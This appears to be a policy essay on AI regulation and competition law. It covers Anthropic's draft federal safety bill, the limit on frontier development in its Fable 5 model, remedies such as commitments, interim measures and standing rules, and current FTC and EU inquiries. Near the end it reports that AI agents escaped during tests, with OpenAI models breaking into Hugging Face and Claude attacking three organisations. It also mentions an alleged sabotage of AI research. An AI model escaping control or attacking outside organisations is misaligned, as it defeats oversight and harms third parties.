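Critics of regulation usually argue that it protects dominant firms. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reproduces a leaked text, written soon after California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, that attributes state AI laws to "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". This view also has financial backing. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million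 to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is better evidence of what a leading lab wants. The draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would require independent evaluators to assess the labs and their frontier models for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger they found. The labs could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

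Only the Commerce Department could then try to block the model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The threshold is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

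Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. That bill has critics of its own. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected the main objections to Anthropic's version:

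- Evaluators could certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for them, and without these, Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
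- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so blocking one might become harder than it is today.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

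Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that industry has always wanted higher risk thresholds, while people worried about AI want lower ones. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. A draft written to win their votes would probably disappoint safety advocates even if its author had no commercial motive.

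### A shield more than a moat

The draft is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to keep small competitors out. Rules would do that only if small firms could hardly afford to comply, and the draft's evaluators would be cheap because they would certify themselves and compete on price. Licensing evaluators, as safety advocates prefer, would make audits more reliable but probably also more expensive, which would hurt small developers more than large ones. Congress could avoid this by exempting small developers or paying for their audits.

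The accusation that Anthropic wanted a shield is much stronger, because the draft would make it difficult to stop any frontier model, including Anthropic's. After June the company had an understandable reason to want court review of the Commerce Department's decisions, since the government had taken its best product off the market with little explanation. But the draft would require the government to prove that a disaster is imminent, and Mowshowitz points out that the government's only inside information may come from an evaluator chosen by the lab. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. That is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, provided that the court hearing follows within days.

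The bill's protection would also be limited. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, which the government used in June. Even if its bill had passed, Anthropic could still have lost Fable 5 for 19 days.

Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the override of state laws to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He offered further discussion of blocking models and of the risk thresholds, which came from California law. The legislation Amodei proposed in the November essay went well beyond the October draft. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic wants only weak rules, although an essay commits the company to less than a bill does.

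In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety works better if the company is the leader. Someone who believes this can sincerely see Anthropic's commercial success as a safety measure.

### Whether size thresholds spare small developers

State laws already try to limit the cost to small firms. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than most startups can pay for. It reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies when it endorsed the law. A law with these thresholds is unlikely to repeat the GDPR's effect on thousands of small vendors, because it doesn't apply to them.

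The thresholds offer less protection to a company that is about to cross them. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier labs already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. The leading labs had therefore already paid most of the cost of complying, while the next company to reach $500 million would have to set up all the required practices at once.

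If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.05 percent of the revenue of a lab earning $10 billion. The smaller company's relative burden would be twenty times as large, but 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives. Phasing in the duties over two or three years would reduce the burden.

Size thresholds also leave a safety gap. A developer that distils a leading model can acquire some of its abilities with much less computing power, so it might build something dangerous without crossing either threshold. A rule based on tests of a model's abilities would cover that developer, but a small company would then have to pay for the tests. If the government ran them at public expense, the company would get the same scrutiny as a large lab without paying for the tests.

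## Applying the Privacy Sandbox arrangement to an AI lab

Suppose that in June 2026 a competition authority had opened a case over Claude Fable 5's limit on frontier AI development, and Anthropic had offered commitments like those Google gave the CMA. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limit, which mainly affected model builders without a frontier model of their own. Some of Google's commitments would have worked for Anthropic with small changes, but at least one could have caused harm. The authority could have sought any of them only if it suspected that Anthropic was dominant, which this section assumes for now.

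### Advance notice

Google's standstill would have kept third-party cookies in place for 60 to 120 days while the CMA reviewed their removal. Google's competitors would have lost nothing in that time, and Chrome users would have been no worse off than before.

A new AI model has no earlier state to preserve during a waiting period. Nobody had used Fable 5 without the limit, for example. Anthropic could have released the model unrestricted for two months, which would have given careless developers the help it wanted to keep from them, or held back the whole model, even though almost none of its customers ask for help with frontier training. If American labs are about five months ahead of foreign ones, a 60-day wait would use up about 40 percent of that lead, and a 120-day wait about 80 percent.

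Whether to review a limit before or after it takes effect depends on how likely the safety claim is to be true. In an invented example, a limit costs customers and competitors $1 million a day and prevents $3 million of harm a day if the lab is right about the danger, but none if it is wrong. Waiting for the review is then better only if the chance that the lab is right is below one in three. For a limit on help with biological weapons, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance justifies imposing the limit before the review. The limit on frontier development is a closer call, because two more months of unrestricted help would probably have changed little.

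For AI, it would usually make more sense to let the limit take effect at once and have the lab notify the authority the same day. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that a US federal task force announced a similar industry-wide requirement to report security incidents immediately. The authority reviewing the limit would then need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to accept it or order changes. Without one, the review could take years, as it did when the French authority let Apple's tracking prompt start and took four years to rule on the design.

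### Consultation

Google had to publish its plans, invite comments and report every quarter on how it had responded. A lab could publish which kinds of work it limits, what happens to a flagged request and how often it flags harmless ones. This would have helped Anthropic in June, because a few conversations with outside developers beforehand would probably have led it to the visible fallback it adopted after the backlash.

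The objection to disclosure is that it helps people get around a limit. Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding the first version. Google faced a milder form of the problem, because ad companies could study its plans and look for new ways to fingerprint browsers, but the worst outcome was more tracking. At an AI lab, someone who learns exactly what a biological weapons classifier blocks can rephrase requests until they pass.

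Much of the conflict disappears if the lab discloses different things to different people. The public needs to know the restricted subjects, what happens after a flag, and the error rates, while only the authority and its monitor need the classifier's thresholds and test requests. The hidden limit in Fable 5 would not have met even this standard, because customers could not tell when it applied to them.

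A consultation also attracts people with money at stake. The replies to the CMA came mostly from ad companies, publishers and their associations. An AI safety limit protects the general public, who are unlikely to write in about pretraining pipelines. An authority would therefore hear a lot about the cost of a limit and little about the danger it addresses, unless it asked a body with expertise in that danger.

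### Equal treatment of Anthropic's own researchers

If Google removed a feature from Chrome, its own ad services had to stop using it too. Under the same rule, Anthropic's staff would have had to do their frontier work with a Claude limited in the same way as the customers' version. That would have answered Jeremy Howard's complaint about Anthropic's own use of its best model.

Applied literally, the rule would go too far, because Anthropic has to use the unrestricted model to find out how dangerous it is and can hardly develop safeguards for abilities it can't examine. But an exemption for safety research would give the company an incentive to label more and more of its work as safety research.

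How equally Anthropic should treat its own staff and outsiders depends on which of its two safety reasons it relies on. Concern about the overall pace of AI development suggests applying the same limit to both, while concern about careless developers suggests exempting staff and any outsiders with equally good safeguards. A commitment could require Anthropic to choose one reason and accept its implications.

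A more modest version would have Anthropic log which staff used the unrestricted model for frontier research and show the logs to a monitor, much as Google's trustee reviewed logs of who had used restricted data. This wouldn't narrow the gap, but it would let the authority see how large it was and whether Anthropic's own researchers work under the cap it put on Claude Fable 5.2.

### A technical monitor and tests for wrongly blocked requests

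An AI lab's equivalent of Google's monitoring trustee would need to see the classifier, a sample of flagged requests and the settings in use on the lab's servers. A trustee with that access could probably have resolved the November 2026 dispute over sabotage of AI research by checking Anthropic's denial.

Such access has risks. Flagged requests can reveal a competitor's plans, and a copy of the classifier would be valuable to anyone trying to defeat it. Few people outside the labs have the skills for the job. The testing group METR would be an obvious candidate, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating it along with the labs. The investigation doesn't prove that METR did anything wrong, but it makes appointing the group harder while it lasts.

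Anthropic could, at little extra cost, ask the embedded evaluators it already works with to check whether its safeguards block competitors unnecessarily. The authority should approve the evaluators first, as the CMA approved Google's trustee, because a lab gains little credibility by picking its own monitor.

The CMA could also insist on particular tests. The most useful one here would count the harmless requests that the classifier blocks. In the earlier hypothetical of a wide, visible limit, 78 percent of flagged requests were harmless, and a monitor could estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points by reading 400 flagged requests chosen at random.

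Measuring what the classifier misses is much harder. In the same example, 10 real frontier requests per million get through, so a monitor would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one. An authority with good figures on blocked customers but none on missed requests would tend to loosen every limit it reviewed. To estimate the miss rate, the monitor could write its own restricted requests, send them from ordinary accounts and count how many succeed. The lab and the monitor would first have to agree in writing on what counts as frontier development, because experts would disagree about many cases.

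### Appeals and an end date

Google's arrangement gave individual firms no right of appeal. A firm could complain to Google or the CMA, and the CMA decided whether to take the matter up. AI customers need a better way to challenge decisions, since a classifier makes a separate decision about each request and gets many of them wrong.

Appeals over single requests would swamp the reviewers and show attackers which wordings work, so it is more realistic to let organisations appeal. Anthropic expected its June limit to affect fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. At that rate, a lab with 300,000 business customers (an invented figure) would have fewer than 300 to consider. Each could describe its work and safeguards to a reviewer outside the lab, who could grant an exemption. The reviewer would have to keep this information from the lab and would need a standard for adequate safeguards. No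 such standard exists yet, so until one does the reviewer would be making policy case by case.

Google's commitments had an end date, and the CMA could release Google from them earlier. A lab's commitments would need similar terms, because the case for limiting an AI model weakens once customers can get equally good help from a model without the limit. An authority could check this every three months with an agreed set of tests. Fable 5.2 did worse than a competitor's model on at least one benchmark of AI development in November, so Anthropic might have had to defend its cap within weeks of announcing it.

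When a competitor matches the lab's model, the test should start a review rather than end the limit automatically. If every lab could drop a safeguard as soon as its least careful competitor caught up, that competitor would set the standard for all of them. The lab should be able to keep the limit if it still prevents some harm. A limit on help with biological weapons probably would, because each additional supplier makes misuse easier. The argument is weaker for limits on help with AI development.

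The promise would also need to cover any restriction on frontier development, whatever its technical form. Anthropic changed the form of its limit twice in five months, so a promise about classifiers would have been out of date by November. Even a broad promise would not let an authority make Anthropic switch off a cap that is part of the model's training. The authority could only ask for a different design in the next model.

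### Whether any lab is dominant

No AI lab is in as strong a position as Google was with Chrome, and some scholars doubt that one ever will be.

Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) responds to legal scholars who fear that one firm or a few will take over the AI market. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI looks like one at first, because training a leading model costs a lot while answering one more question costs little. A lab with more users might also collect more data, build a better model and attract still more users.

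Goldstein and Salib reply that being slightly behind is far cheaper than being first. A model's ability grows slowly with computing power, roughly following a power law. If ability grew with the tenth root of computing power (an exponent invented for illustration), a model 10 percent less capable than the leader would need only about 35 percent as much computing power. Better algorithms lower the cost further. Followers such as DeepSeek can therefore release models about six months later that would once have led the field, often for free. Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it did, because labs now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

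Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now, even if some exists, because the prospect of temporary profits attracts funding for research. This is a convincing reason not to regulate prices, but it is less convincing for a startup that a lab has cut off, because six months is a long time to wait for a tool that competitors already use. Their forecast also depends on trailing labs being free to catch up, and an effective ban on distillation might slow them down. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where a lab's owner or investor may also have market power.

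A firm can be legally dominant without being a natural monopoly, since the legal question concerns its present position. The evidence suggests that Anthropic is not dominant in this sense either. Its estimated 40 percent of the enterprise market is below the share that normally suffices for a finding of dominance in the EU, its customers have been able to switch for at least some work, and it has cut its prices. Article 102 can also apply to several firms that are dominant together, and the three largest labs had a combined share of almost 90 percent. But an authority would have to show that they act as one on the market, which is hard to reconcile with how often the top positions have changed.

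The answer might change if the market were defined more narrowly. In April 2026 a security company might have argued that Claude Mythos Preview had no substitute. But OpenAI was supplying a rival model by June, so a case on that basis would probably have failed before the authority finished defining the market.

On the current evidence, no lab is dominant in AI models, so an authority would have had little basis for demanding commitments from Anthropic in June. The clauses would have to come from a voluntary agreement, a new law or an authority that could act on grounds other than dominance.

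### Who could judge the safety claim

Britain's nearest equivalent of the ICO for AI is the AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 before its release. The institute could measure how much an unrestricted model speeds up frontier development and how much of that speedup a limit removes, which a competition authority could not do alone.

The institute would be a weaker partner than the ICO. The ICO enforces a statute that defines what firms may do with personal data, whereas no British law defines an acceptable pace of AI development. The institute also depends on labs to give it access. A lab could grant less if the results might be used against it in a competition case, so Parliament would probably have to give the institute a right of access first. Even the ICO never worked out how much privacy the end of third-party cookies would bring, so an authority shouldn't expect a security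 institute to put a single value on safety.

The European Commission is better placed in principle, because it enforces both competition law and the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office has been able to investigate and fine model developers since 2 August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. One institution could therefore judge both the danger and the harm to competitors. But a lab that expects the AI Office to fine it over one matter has a reason to tell the office as little as possible about another.

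### Interim measures and the WhatsApp case

Competition authorities have recently used interim measures, or temporary orders, in a case where AI companies were the ones that lost access.

Meta owns the messaging service WhatsApp and has its own chatbot, Meta AI. Other companies, including OpenAI, had offered their chatbots to WhatsApp users through Meta's business interface. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that banned providers of AI assistants from using the interface from 15 January 2026. A spokesperson said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", as Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025) reported.

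Italy acted first. Its competition authority had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta gave Meta AI too much prominence in WhatsApp. On 25 November it extended the case to the new terms, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) explains that the ban in those terms might seriously and irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended.

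The European Commission opened its own case in December. In March 2026 Meta let other chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October. It had found only preliminarily that Meta was dominant in messaging apps and had abused its position, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest.

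The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejects Meta's claim that technical strain on its systems justified excluding the chatbots, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera (2026) also said, in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, that Meta had given no convincing justification. If the strain was real, Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged enough to cover its costs, and either would have been less restrictive than a ban.

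Meta reasonably objected that the remedy gives some of the world's largest companies free access to a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). A fee based on cost would have met this objection, but setting one takes time and detailed accounts, and the Commission wanted to act quickly.

The order may not survive in court. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and a court suspended them within months because the legal case was open to serious doubt. In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether rival chatbots can do without WhatsApp. The legal blogger escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, thinks this question doesn't arise, because Meta built the interface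 for outsiders to use. The EU's highest court had held in a case about Google's Android Auto that a firm that opens a platform to others can't rely on the lenient rules for refusing to supply. The Commission's description of WhatsApp and the new guidelines both follow this reasoning, so Meta probably has the weaker argument.

Interim measures would suit the Fable 5 limit poorly. Ribera stressed that the Commission was only asking Meta to go back to what it had been doing. Fable 5 had no earlier version without the limit, so an order would have forced Anthropic to offer something new. A mistaken order could also do more harm. If the Commission is wrong about WhatsApp, Meta carries some extra traffic for a few years, but an authority that wrongly suspended a safeguard against biological weapons could not undo the consequences. A capacity claim is also easier to check than a safety claim, because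 the authority can compare it with usage figures. An authority could have checked Anthropic's first explanation for reducing Windsurf's supply, a shortage of capacity, in the same way.

In June, a narrower order could have worked, one that left the limit in place but required Anthropic to tell customers when it applied. This would have ended the secrecy, the worst feature of the design, with little loss of safety, since the people most likely to evade the limit had probably already read about it in the system card.

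### Fines and standing rules

A fine comes too late to fix a design that changes every few months. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* cites a study for the Commission that found investigations into breaches of EU competition law take almost four years on average. Fable 5's hidden limit lasted two days. The threat of a fine might still make a lab more careful, particularly about the reasons it writes down.

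With standing rules, regulators don't have to prove an abuse each time. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Those that operate phone software, for example, must allow other companies' app stores and give competing devices and services access to the same features their own products use. A gatekeeper may still take measures to protect the integrity of its hardware or software, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate.

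That allowance would not help a lab much even if the Act covered AI labs. The frontier limit is supposed to protect the public from what others might build, not to protect Claude from damage. For public-protection reasons like this, the Act has a separate exemption covering public health and public security, and the Commission decides whether to grant it. A lab would have to persuade a public body of the danger, which seems right for such a claim. The Act's list of services does not include AI models, but it does include virtual assistants and search engines, so some chatbots might qualify.

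Britain's rules for firms with strategic market status are more flexible, because the CMA writes them for each firm. To qualify, a firm must have substantial and entrenched market power as well as strategic importance. A firm that breaks a rule can avoid a finding against it by showing that the benefit to users outweighs the harm to competition, that the benefit could not be achieved without the conduct, and that the conduct is proportionate. A lab could defend a sound safeguard on that basis. But a lab whose lead lasts only a few months hardly has entrenched market power, and the CMA left out the Gemini assistant when it designated Google's search service in October 2025.

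| | Commitments | Fine | Interim measures | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the authority have to find a breach? | No | Yes | Only a preliminary one in the EU | No, but it must first designate the firm |
| How long it took | 13 months for Google | Nearly 4 years for Apple in France | 1 month in Italy and 8 in the EU for Meta, counting from the extended case and the new terms | Up to 9 months to designate a firm in Britain |
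| What it can change | The design, in detail | The firm's incentives | Usually restores the earlier terms | The firm's general conduct |
| Main problem for a limit like Fable 5's | No lab is clearly dominant | The limit changes before the case ends | There may be no earlier terms to restore | No lab has entrenched power over AI models |

Rogers and Fila, in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, explain that the Commission has rarely used interim measures because lawyers think the legal threshold is hard to meet. The Meta order is only its second under the current rules, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera said the Commission would use the power again in similar circumstances, which makes the power a more credible threat to large platforms.

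AI safety legislation would be better suited to the labs than any of these tools, since it can apply whether or not a firm is dominant. The law that Amodei proposed in November would already require testing and embedded evaluators. Congress could add a duty to publish error rates, an outside appeal process and a regular review of limits that fall on competitors. Each could apply only above a size threshold, so that small developers don't have to pay for it.

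### What regulators are investigating

As of early December 2026, the two main public inquiries into the labs concerned safety incidents and risks to consumers, and neither was about shutting out competitors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law in the United States, confirmed on 30 September an inquiry it had begun over the summer. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to make executives testify, according to Curi. An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the demands concerned possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues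 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

The FTC could widen the inquiry, since it also has antitrust powers. Consumer protection law might reach the original Fable 5 limit more easily than antitrust law, because it covers deception by firms of any size. But Anthropic disclosed the limit in its system card, which would make deception harder to prove. Nothing in the reports suggests that the FTC is looking at the limit.

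The European inquiry is about AI agents that escaped during tests in the summer. OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both labs for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

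It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both labs were testing their models. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

Pressure on the labs over competition has come from customers. Users in Florida and California brought the complaint over the alleged pact to slow down AI, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. No competition authority appears to have announced a case over Fable 5's limit, Project Glasswing or the bans on distillation.

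The safety inquiries could nevertheless affect the labs' competitors. A lab that faces a large fine for what its agents did has a strong reason to restrict its models further, and it will describe each new restriction as a safeguard. Neither the AI Office nor the FTC, in its consumer inquiry, has to consider whether those restrictions harm smaller developers most.
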